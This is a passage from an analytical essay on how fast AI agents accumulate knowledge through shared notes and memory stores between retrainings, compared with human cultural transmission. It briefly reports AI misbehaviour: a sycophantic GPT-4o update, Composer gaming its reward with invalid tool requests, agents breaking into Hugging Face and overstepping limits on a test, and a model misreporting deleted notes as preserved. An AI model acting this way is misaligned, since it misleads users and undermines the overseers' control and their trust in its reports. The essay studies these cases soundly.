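The modern demographic transition happened only once, and it spread between countries that influenced one another, so the many national declines are not independent tests. There is also no second human species with slower culture but similar brains and desires to compare with ours. A ratio of 40 from this history makes it reasonable to check which way behaviour is moving and how strongly the slower process corrects it, but there is no evidence that selection stops controlling behaviour at that ratio.

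## How fast do AI systems gather and pass on knowledge without retraining?

AI agents can reuse a lesson on the next task, sometimes within half a minute of learning it. So far, this speed has produced little lasting improvement. In most experiments with language models, the gains come early and then level off, and agents with memory often do worse than agents without it when researchers change the order or mix of tasks.

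### How a lesson gets from one task to the next

Suppose a coding agent spends an hour finding out that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running. A knowledge store can pass this lesson on without any change to the weights, usually in six steps:

1. The agent, or a second model, condenses the record of the work into a short note and saves it.
2. When a new task arrives, a search program picks out the notes that resemble it most.
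3. The software adds those notes to the model's context, which is the text a model can read at one time.
4. The model acts on the notes. The same weights now produce different behaviour because they have different text to work on.
5. After the task, the agent corrects, merges or deletes notes in the light of what happened.
6. Any other agent with access to the store can retrieve the note too.

As with early stone tools, fast copying doesn't guarantee progress. A note could reach a thousand agents in a second and still be wrong, lose its meaning as agents rewrite it, or lead to no further discoveries.

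A simple model separates these possibilities. Suppose agents add n useful lessons to a store in each round of work and lose a fraction d of those already there through bad rewriting or failed searches. The formula for the lag behind a moving optimum applies here too, so the store stops growing at n / d lessons. With 10 new lessons and a 5 per cent loss each round, it levels off at 200. Shorter rounds make it reach that limit sooner but don't raise the limit.

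Knowledge compounds if old lessons help agents find new ones. If each stored lesson leads to g new ones per round, the stock grows as long as g exceeds d, the fraction of lessons lost per round. With g at 0.06 and d at 0.05, it doubles about every 70 rounds. Human culture seems to have started compounding when people began to improve on what they inherited, so evidence of compounding matters more here than fast copying.

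### Generations of simple game players

An experiment from before the recent work on agent memory shows knowledge accumulating in a very simple form. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used small neural networks that learned games by trial and error. In one game, the agent guesses a hidden sequence of digits. In another, it explores a grid of 49 squares, seeing only the nine in front of it, and must reach a series of goals in the right order. In the third, it looks for a short route through several cities without seeing where all of them are.

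After training the agents, the researchers fixed the weights. Each agent still had an internal state, a memory that changed as it played. Each generation made several attempts at the same game. On the first attempt, a newcomer could watch the best player of the previous generation. It saw less of that player on each later attempt and played the last one alone. The next generation then watched the best newcomer.

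To count as accumulation, the last of several generations had to beat a single agent that had learned for as long as all the generations combined. The last generation did so in the digit game and on the grid. Routes between cities also got shorter over the generations, but that comparison is weaker because the single agent meant to have the long lifetime failed to learn the game in training.

Accumulation depended on a balance between copying and exploring. The agents had trained alongside an expert that could see the answers, and the researchers made it commit errors. If it made too few, the agents came to rely on it and later generations improved less. If it made too many, the agents never learned to make good use of their predecessors.

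In another version of the experiment, each generation trained from scratch while watching the one before. In the digit game, one round of learning from predecessors beat a single training run as long as five generations. On the city routes, two generations were enough to beat the single run, but later generations added much less. This version changes the weights, so it doesn't show learning between retrainings, but it does show gains shrinking even where accumulation works.

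The games are tiny, and the researchers' program chose the best player of each generation for the next generation to watch. An agent reading stored notes, however, usually has to judge for itself which ones to copy.

### Notes that language models write for themselves

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave language models a page of notes to read before answering each question. After answering, the model rewrites the notes to keep whatever seems useful. It is never told whether its answer was right, so it has to judge that itself. In some versions, it also looks up the three most similar earlier questions and its answers to them.

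The most striking result came from a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in a series of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a short program that tries every combination and saved it in the notes. From then on it mostly ran the program. It solved 99 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 10 per cent without the notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same note-keeping method, kept doing the arithmetic itself and improved only from 12 to 14 per cent.

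Suzgun and colleagues also tested the models with a better prompt but an empty page of notes, which shows how much of each gain came from memory.

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Better prompt, no notes | Best score with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 puzzles with the number 24 | GPT-4o | 10% | 19% | 99% |
| 100 puzzles with the number 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 10% | 14% |
| 250 equations with missing operators | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8% | 56.4% | 100% |
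| 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50% |
| 30 problems from the 2024 AIME | GPT-4o | 20% | 36.7% | 40% |
| 250 engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

Claude's score on the mathematics contest more than doubled, but half of the improvement came from the prompt. The notes helped Claude solve four more of the 30 problems, and GPT-4o only one more.

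The largest gains came where a single discovery solved every later problem. The model learns very quickly in these cases, but once it has found the trick it has nothing left to improve. Claude's progress on 198 difficult science questions looks more like accumulation. Its score rose gradually as the notes filled up and ended at 68.7 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent when the notes were left empty.

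Other researchers have tried to make the notes more general. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has agents draw lessons from failures as well as successes. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes several short notes, each with a title, a one-line description and the lesson itself. The program stores them, and agents retrieve the most relevant ones for later tasks.

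This raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points with three models on 684 web-browsing tasks, such as managing an online shop. The best model went from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent. On a collection of real software bugs, the same model went from 54 to 57.4 per cent. Agents also needed fewer steps, especially on tasks they completed.

Lessons drawn from imperfect judgements still helped. In the shopping tasks, the judging model was right only 72.7 per cent of the time, and success rates hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent. Learning from failures as well as successes raised the success rate on these tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

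Ouyang and colleagues also followed one strategy in the store as it developed. It began as advice to look for the right link on a page. Later versions were instructions to check that the agent had the right user, then to use search filters to avoid missing anything, and finally to compare its findings with the task's requirements. This looks like building on earlier knowledge, but it is a single case, chosen as an illustration.

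In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the rewritten page with a list of separate items. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The program adds new lessons to the end of the list and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 56.1 per cent when the agent learned during the test, and to 59.5 per cent when it had also practised beforehand.

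In their experiments with the right answers available during practice, one pass through the tasks raised the average score by 14.4 points, and allowing up to five passes added only 2.6 more. Practice took 9,517 seconds for 357 attempts, or about 27 seconds per attempt, so a lesson from one attempt could influence another very soon afterwards.

ACE worked less well without reliable feedback. When the agent labelled terms in financial documents without access to the right answers, its score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent. Its score on financial calculations still rose, from 67.5 to 78.5 per cent.

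A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets the method of writing notes evolve and reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. This shortens each cycle of learning but doesn't by itself raise the level at which learning stops.

### When the tasks come in a different order

Later tests have been much less favourable. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that saves step-by-step routines from successful tasks. They ran every experiment three times, whereas most earlier studies of such agents reported a single run.

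ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 per cent on the full set of 812 web tasks from WebArena, one of the tests Ouyang and colleagues had used. With only three runs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the rate slightly.

Ye and colleagues then noticed that the standard task order starts with easy tasks. An agent without memory solves around 75 per cent of the early tasks but fewer than 40 per cent of those after about the 150th. When they shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points turned into a loss of 4.5. Real users don't arrange their requests from easy to hard, so the shuffled result is probably the better guide to real use.

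Memory also made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Early luck affects which notes an agent writes, and those notes affect what it does later, so two agents with identical weights can end up behaving quite differently.

Many of the bad notes were plausible. Some recommended sending commands directly to a website's software, although the agents could use only a browser. Giving the note-writing model more feedback and more information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31 per cent of the loss under shuffling. Ye and colleagues could not account for the rest.

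*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. In the first arrangement, the agent kept a separate memory for each benchmark. In the second, it carried one memory through all six in turn. In the third, it was given all 300 tasks mixed at random.

GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8 per cent without memory. A method called A-Mem, which links related notes, raised the average in all three arrangements, reaching 50.4 per cent with mixed tasks. ReasoningBank and a method that writes reusable skills both lowered the average in all three. ACE lowered GPT-5.4's score on AppWorld from 44.6 to 39.1 per cent with a separate memory, and to 32.9 per cent with mixed tasks. Zhang and colleagues had found large gains on AppWorld, but with a different model and more tasks.

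Some of these results are very noisy. On simulated telephone-company support, A-Mem with a separate memory averaged 50 per cent over three random orders, plus or minus 36 points, so the average is a poor guide to how the method would perform in a single run.

How much a model benefits from memory depends on its strength, but a stronger model doesn't always benefit more. Yan and colleagues found that memory harmed the weakest of their three models, and that a middling model gained more than a stronger one. Suzgun and colleagues had found that small models benefited little, because they produced too few correct solutions to fill their notes with good advice. A highly capable model may have less to gain because it already knows much of what the notes would contain.

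Ye and colleagues' results fit that explanation. On the same 684 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used, a newer model without memory scored 55.3 per cent, slightly more than the older model had scored with ReasoningBank's notes. The models in all these studies are no longer the strongest available, so current systems may write better notes, or need them less.

Other recent tests have also had mixed results. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long series of connected tasks, a system called Prime Agent benefited from its experience in 19 of 20 series at one level of the benchmark. At the next level, it benefited in only eight of 24 and did worse in 13. Another system, Adaptive Auto-Harness, improved in 15 of the same 24. *EvoLink-Bench* attributes such differences partly to interference, in which an agent applies a lesson from one kind of task to another where it doesn't hold.

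Skill libraries, which store working procedures or code instead of advice, have a similar record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these libraries, cites a benchmark on which agents' self-written skills lowered scores by 1.3 points on average and improved only one of the five configurations. *SkillComposer* (2026) cites evidence that carefully selected skills can help a great deal, but help less when agents must find and adapt them under realistic conditions.

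*SoK* contrasts this with Voyager, an agent that learned to play a video game by writing small programs. Voyager ran each program in the game and kept it only if it worked. An easy, reliable test like this filters out bad lessons before anyone copies them. Voyager's case is much closer to the number puzzle, where a program can check every answer, than to advice on running an online shop.

### What gets lost

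Unlike an apprentice potter copying a jar, software can copy a note perfectly. Most losses occur when a model rewrites or summarises the notes. Zhang and colleagues recorded an extreme case in an agent that used Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, discarding more than 99 per cent of the text. Accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had achieved without notes.

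Suzgun and colleagues noticed a subtler version of this problem. Models are better at reading long texts than at reproducing them, so a model sometimes replaced a section of its notes with a remark that the earlier content was preserved, even though that content was gone.

Small losses add up too. If each rewrite keeps 99 per cent of the lessons, about 55 per cent of the original ones survive 60 rewrites, but fewer than 5 per cent survive if each rewrite keeps 95 per cent. A system that revises its notes every half minute would make 60 rewrites in half an hour, so a short cultural generation time also speeds up forgetting.

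Keeping everything can also make a system perform worse. When Suzgun and colleagues put all the earlier questions and answers into GPT-4o's context, its score on the 2024 mathematics contest fell from 20 to 13.3 per cent. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents can lose their early gains, and eventually do worse than agents with no memory, if they keep adding experience without consolidating it.

New lessons can also damage old skills. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model stayed fixed and only the agent's memory changed. The agent learned from one series of tasks, then updated its memory on another. When it was tested on the first kind of task again, the new notes interfered with the old skill. Making a note harder to change each time it proved useful reduced the problem, but this could presumably also protect a mistaken note that had worked by luck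 several times.

### Many agents and one store

Sharing should help most when agents do different things, because each can then supply what the others lack. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a common store where agents leave records of their work for others to use. Any agent can both add and retrieve records, even if the agents have different goals and run on different models.

Agents working at the same time may still be slow to learn from one another. In *RSIAgent* (2026), agents on several projects start from the same copy of the memory and cannot see each other's work. When they finish, they add their lessons one at a time, each checking its lessons against the memory as the previous agent left it. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's notes, but other agents can't use a discovery until the next wave of projects. If 20 projects each take an hour, all 20 agents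 could spend that hour discovering the same thing.

*OpenKAGE* (2026) shares code and written advice differently. A new skill enters the shared library as exact code, because even a small change could stop it from working. For advice, a periodic merger combines different wordings of the same idea, records which claims several agents have confirmed, and looks for conditions that explain contradictions. For example, two agents might disagree about a method because one tried it by day and the other at night. Advice therefore spreads later and less exactly than code, but it gets some checking first.

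Knowledge grows more slowly than the number of agents. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same discoveries, so their lessons are likely to overlap more than those of an equal number of people. Each agent can also read only a limited amount. If 1,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day and write a 200-token note on each task, they produce 10,000 notes a day. The longest contexts in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* held 86,000 tokens, enough for 430 of these notes, or about an hour of the group's output. How much agents can use of the rest depends on how well the system merges and searches notes.

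Notes don't always transfer well between different models. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they gave a small model a larger model's notes, because the small model couldn't always interpret or apply them. The newer method in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* still loses performance when notes pass from a strong model to a weak one, but 4 to 7 per cent less than earlier methods.

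The best evidence that a group of language models can build on its own discoveries comes from a system that also retrains them. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), groups of small models solved mathematical problems, checked each other's solutions, saved the ones that passed and then trained on them. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, closer to those of models many times larger. Removing parts of the system showed that peer checking contributed most to keeping good solutions, and that training on those solutions sustained the improvement from one round to the next.

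This result suggests that stored notes alone may not be enough for continued growth. It also makes the distinction between the inner and outer loops less clear, because the agents' discoveries went straight into retraining.

### Moltbook

The largest public discussion site for AI agents outside the laboratory is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and is only for agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's front page showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Many of the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, so in principle they could take useful tips back to their work.

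The agents probably teach each other less than these totals suggest. There were far fewer posts than registered agents, so more than a million agents had probably never posted anything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than researchers find in human social and economic systems. A few popular posts could therefore reach many agents quickly, whether or not they contained good advice.

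The same paper cites another study, which found language that encourages action in 18.4 per cent of posts. This shows that agents often tell each other to do things, but not that the readers obeyed or did their work any better afterwards.

Similar language is also weak evidence of learning. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compares the wording and meaning of posts on Moltbook, which can show agents becoming more alike. But two agents may use the same phrases because they run on the same model. To show that Moltbook spreads useful knowledge and not only style, researchers would need to follow a particular lesson from a post to its readers, then check whether those readers did better on a relevant task than similar agents that had not seen it.

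### Speed, gains and compounding compared

| Mechanism | Time from discovery to reuse | Measured gain | Evidence of compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the best player of the previous generation (Cook and colleagues) | Next generation of attempts at a game | Later generations beat one agent with the same total experience in two of three games | Yes, but only in very simple games |
| One page of notes, rewritten after each question (Suzgun and colleagues) | Next question | From 10% to 99% on one puzzle, none on some other tests | Weak: the largest gains came from one reusable trick |
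| Searchable lessons from successes and failures (Ouyang and colleagues) | Next similar task | 4.6 to 8.3 points at first; in Ye and colleagues' tests, a gain of 1.5 or, with shuffled tasks, a loss of 4.5 | One example of a strategy improving in stages |
| List of separate lessons (Zhang and colleagues) | About half a minute in practice sessions | Up to 17.1 points on AppWorld; losses with GPT-5.4 in Yan and colleagues' tests | Weak: repeated practice added little after the first pass |
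| Skills that agents write for themselves (*SoK*) | Next task that calls for the skill | An average loss of 1.3 points on one benchmark | None on that benchmark |
| Solutions checked by other models and used in training (Zhuang) | Next round | 8.8 to 18.9 points | Yes, but with changes to the weights |
| Posts on Moltbook (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*) | As soon as another agent reads the post | Unknown | Unknown |

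## Which AI deployments come near the human ratio?

A company whose agents reuse each other's notes within an hour is well past the human ratio of 300 if we count rounds of copying, but no known deployment comes close if we count lasting improvement. The answer also depends on the time between updates to the weights, which ranges from about two hours to more than a year.

### How often new weights arrive

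Release dates give the easiest estimate. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's release index and *Model Release Notes* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the last date comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of the company's announcements.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release |
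|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The median gap up to GPT-6 Astra is eight weeks, and adding GPT-6.2 Astra leaves it unchanged. But the table includes only the leading models. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Including these reduces the median gap to four weeks.

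A model's weights can also change without a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks, each involving new training. But some announced changes leave the weights alone. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation.

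Someone who always switched to the strongest model from any company would get new weights at a similar pace. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. But the new leader often comes from a different developer, which may never have tried to fix the old leader's faults.

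### How long old weights and old notes survive

Users don't all switch on release day. GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT for 174 days, from 23 April to 14 October 2026. GPT-5.2 lasted 183 days, based on the retirement date in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), and GPT-5.6 will have lasted 167 if OpenAI retires it on 23 December as planned. A user who keeps each model until it is retired gets new weights about every 25 weeks, a third as often as the release dates suggest. OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones, according to a company post quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

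Companies that build their own software on these models can keep them longer. They reach the models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. GPT-5.5 remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT. When OpenAI announces a model's retirement, developers can still use it until a stated shutdown date. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later, according to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026). Microsoft's Azure service also offers OpenAI's models but retires them on a separate schedule.

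Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will stay available for at least a year, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Models with downloadable weights can be used indefinitely. OpenAI published two in August 2025 for teams to run on their own machines, and a team with a copy can keep using it regardless of what OpenAI does.

Knowledge stores can also outlast the weights. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued on newer models, which then read what the old models wrote, including their mistakes. Much the same happens when a company replaces the model behind its agents but keeps their notes, so updating the weights doesn't reset the whole system.

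### Retraining within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains some of its models several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the process for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor gives users a version of the model, records which suggestions they accept, and adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

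In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of being accepted, is above 25 per cent, so the model learns not to make suggestions with a lower chance. After retraining, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

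The method needs speed because it works properly only with data on the behaviour of the model version it is adjusting, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, extend the method to Composer, a model that can write code, read files and run commands. They turn billions of tokens from real use into rewards, update all the weights, test whether the model has become worse, and release the result if it hasn't. The whole process takes about five hours.

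A fault may take much longer than that to disappear. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are noisy and that progress requires large batches of data. In a test with users, retraining raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. They don't report how many five-hour updates this took.

### Withdrawals, tests and waiting times

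A developer can act quickly without retraining by restoring an earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty weights were in full use for roughly four days. Six weeks later OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had detected more content that needed flagging.

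Going back to an earlier version works only if that version doesn't have the fault. It also doesn't remove notes that agents wrote while the faulty version was running.

New weights have to pass tests before release, so a correction can take longer than the gap between releases suggests. In 2025 OpenAI's checks included automated tests, trials by experts, safety evaluations and an experiment with a small number of users. For the most advanced models, testers also tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say how long these checks take, but the release of GPT-5.6 is a rough guide. OpenAI first offered it as a limited preview under a government access process and expected to make it more widely available in the following weeks.

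The training data can be older still. TecAdmin lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, which means its main training data contain little or nothing from later months. The model came out more than four months after the end of June. If users first noticed a bad habit in July, the model could not have learned to avoid it from the main training data, although it might have in later stages of training.

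Suppose a developer releases a model every eight weeks but finalizes its contents six weeks before release. If a bad habit appears at a random time, the next cutoff is four weeks away on average, and the release comes six weeks after that. If agents pass the habit on every hour, it can go through 1,680 rounds of transmission in those ten weeks.

### When retraining makes things worse

The GPT-4o update was itself a retraining. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. Users' stored memories sometimes worsened the flattery that the new weights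 produced, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

Cursor's fast retraining went wrong in a similar way. Its programmers had been discarding examples with invalid tool requests, so Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second problem in their monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, retraining every five hours would have reinforced the habit almost five times a day.

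Other releases do appear to correct a fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether models stay within their limits when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, published at Astra's launch.

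The retraining interval therefore measures how often a correction could arrive. The number of useful corrections is smaller by an unknown amount.

### A company with a shared store

Suppose a company has 100 coding agents that share one knowledge store and work day and night. One hour after an agent writes a note, another agent uses it and immediately writes an improved version. Every eight weeks, all the agents move to new weights. The interval comes from OpenAI's releases, and the other inputs are assumptions. The number of rounds per retraining is

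8 weeks × 7 days × 24 hours ÷ 1 hour per round = 1,344

That is about 4.5 times the 300 rounds that a monthly human practice gets in a 25-year generation. Small changes to the case can reverse the verdict:

| Change to the case | Rounds per retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 1,344 |
| Agents work 40 hours a week | 320 |
| Only one use in ten leads to a new version of the note | 134 |
| New weights arrive every four weeks | 672 |
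| The company keeps each model for 25 weeks | 4,200 |
| The company keeps a model in the API for 491 days | 11,784 |
| The developer withdraws faulty weights after four days | 96 |

The third row may be the most realistic. An agent that reads a note but writes none has received a lesson without passing it on. If nine in ten uses end that way, a full round takes ten hours on average, and the company's ratio falls below the human one.

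The human figure depends just as much on how often people pass a practice on. In 25 years, a practice goes through 25 rounds if they pass it on yearly and 1,300 if they pass it on weekly, which is almost as many as the company's notes go through in eight weeks.

### The other four regimes

A chatbot without memory gets no rounds, no matter how rarely the developer retrains it. A long conversation is a small exception, because it stores knowledge until the user abandons it.

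The second regime is one agent with its own memory. If it uses each note the day after writing it, it completes 56 rounds in eight weeks and 174 during GPT-5.5's time in ChatGPT, both below 300. Practice can be much faster. At 27 seconds per attempt, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent would complete 179,200 rounds in eight weeks. But the gains in those experiments came mostly from the first pass, so most of the rounds would probably achieve nothing.

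ChatGPT's number of users doesn't bring it nearer the human ratio, because memories that aren't shared don't form a common culture. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but each account keeps its own memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

Agents with different owners, the third of these regimes, have no single retraining interval because they use models from several developers and some owners keep old versions. If four developers have equal shares of the agents and each releases a model every eight weeks, a new model arrives every two weeks on average but reaches at most a quarter of the agents. An agent that has just received better weights can keep reading advice from agents that haven't.

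If an agent picks up a tip one day after another posts it, tips can be passed on 56 times between weight changes when everyone changes weights every eight weeks. That is well below the human ratio of 300. The number rises to 491, well above the human ratio, if owners keep their models for as long as the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have stayed in the API.

If the odds that an agent uses a tip double every day, the tip takes 6.6 days to spread from 1 to 50 per cent of agents. That is about eight times faster than waiting eight weeks for new weights, while the ratio in the human example is about 570. To match that ratio, the tip would have to spread from 1 to 50 per cent of agents in less than two and a half hours.

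The last regime updates the weights continually from use, as Cursor does. With a five-hour interval, notes that agents rewrite hourly go through only five rounds between updates. Reaching 300 rounds would require agents to use and rewrite the notes every minute, and the 27-second pace of the practice sessions would give 667. Frequent retraining therefore greatly lowers the number of rounds, but the number can still be high if agents rewrite their notes quickly enough.

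### Counting updates instead

Pope's count, before rounding, was 120,000 surviving brain updates for each generation of selection.

Suppose each of the company's 100 agents writes one note an hour, and one note in ten is both new and worth keeping. That gives 13,440 kept notes per retraining, about a ninth of Pope's figure. About 900 agents would match his figure if each still discovered new things at the same rate, which is unlikely for copies of the same model doing similar work.

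The same agents doing the same work can come out far below the human ratio or far above it, depending on what we count as an update. Pope counts tiny changes in a brain, two every second, so a whole note may be too large a unit. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second and every token counts as an update, the 100 agents produce about 24 billion updates in eight weeks. Keeping 1 in 10,000, as Pope does, leaves 2.4 million, which is 20 times his human figure.

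Counting retrainings has the same problem. Following Pope, we would count one kept note as equal to one retraining, although a retraining can change the model's behaviour on every task and a note may only record which database to switch on. If a note counts as a thousandth of a retraining, the company's ratio falls from 13,440 to about 13.

Suppose 100,000 agents with different owners each post one note a day, and others keep one note in 100. That gives 56,000 kept notes in eight weeks, about half of Pope's figure, and 491,000 in 491 days, about four times that figure. The keeping rate is lower here because attention on sites such as Moltbook goes to a small minority of posts.

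### Measuring the improvement that lasts

The fairest comparison with Perreault's ratio of about 40 would divide how much stored notes change an agent's performance between retrainings by how much new weights change it. Nobody has measured this on a working deployment, but two studies described earlier allow a rough calculation because they used the same 684 web-browsing tasks.

Notes added 7.2 percentage points to the 46.7 per cent that Ouyang and colleagues' best model scored without them. Ye and colleagues' newer model scored 55.3 per cent without notes. If we treat the difference between the two models as the effect of new weights, that effect is 8.6 points, and

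ratio = 7.2 / 8.6 ≈ 0.8

The calculation is crude, because the newer model may not be a retrained version of the older one and the two teams may have run the tasks differently. It also uses a favourable result for memory. The 1.5-point gain that Ye and colleagues found would make the ratio about 0.2, and the 4.5-point loss they found on shuffled tasks would make it negative.

A ratio of 40 is impossible on this test because scores stop at 100 per cent. Even if notes had enabled the older model to complete every task, they would have added 53.3 points, about six times the effect of the new weights. Arrowheads, by contrast, can go on changing for thousands of years. A low ratio on such a test therefore can't rule out large changes in behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

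New weights may also make old notes redundant. The improvement from notes would then shrink at each retraining instead of accumulating.

Dividing by the effect of one retraining would be misleading for Cursor, because it splits its retraining into small steps. If the 2.28 per cent gain in Composer's lasting edits had taken 20 updates, each would have added about 0.11 per cent, and notes that added 1 per cent in five hours would give a ratio of about nine. A fair comparison would cover the gains from notes and from retraining over the same number of weeks, but Cursor has published no such figures for notes.

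| Regime | Time until reuse; retraining interval | Rounds of copying (human example: 300) | Kept updates (Pope: 120,000) | Retained improvement (Perreault: about 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without memory | No reuse; 8 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with its own memory | 1 day; 8 weeks | 56 | 56, if it writes ten notes a day and keeps one in ten | −0.5 to 0.8 in the rough calculation |
| A company's 100 agents with a shared store | 1 hour; 8 weeks | 1,344 | 13,440 | Unknown |
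| 100,000 agents with different owners | 1 day; 8 weeks to 491 days | 56 to 491 | 56,000 to 491,000 | Unknown |
| 100 agents with continually updated weights | 1 hour; 5 hours | 5 | 50, if each writes hourly and keeps one note in ten | Unknown |

### The input that matters most

The time until reuse and the retraining interval vary widely between deployments, but a company can read both from its own records. It is much harder to find out whether stored lessons lead to new ones faster than the store loses lessons.

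Suppose the company's lessons compound as in the earlier example, where each stored lesson yields 0.06 new lessons per round (g = 0.06) and 5% of stored lessons are lost per round (d = 0.05). The 1,344 rounds between retrainings would then allow about 19 doublings, multiplying the stock more than 600,000 times. No real store could sustain that growth, but even a few doublings would matter.

If we swap the two numbers, so that g is 0.05 and d is 0.06, and keep the 1,344 rounds, the stock no longer grows. It shrinks by 1 per cent per round unless agents add lessons from elsewhere, and if they add them steadily, it levels off. Most experiments on language models with fixed weights look like this second case, but they rarely run for close to 1,344 rounds.

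## Would the same ratio have the same effect in AI?

The same ratio would probably not have the same effect in AI, because developers can correct a model much more strongly than selection corrects a species. But they can do this only if their training and tests cover what the agents have stored. In experiments, a few rounds of stored experience were enough to make agents less safe. In one experiment, the same number of rounds led to opposite outcomes, so the number of rounds between retrainings predicts little by itself.

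### How much of the lag does a retraining remove?

The lag formula, k / c, also applies to retraining. Here k is how far stored knowledge shifts a behaviour between two retrainings, and c, the correction fraction, is the share of the lag that one retraining removes.

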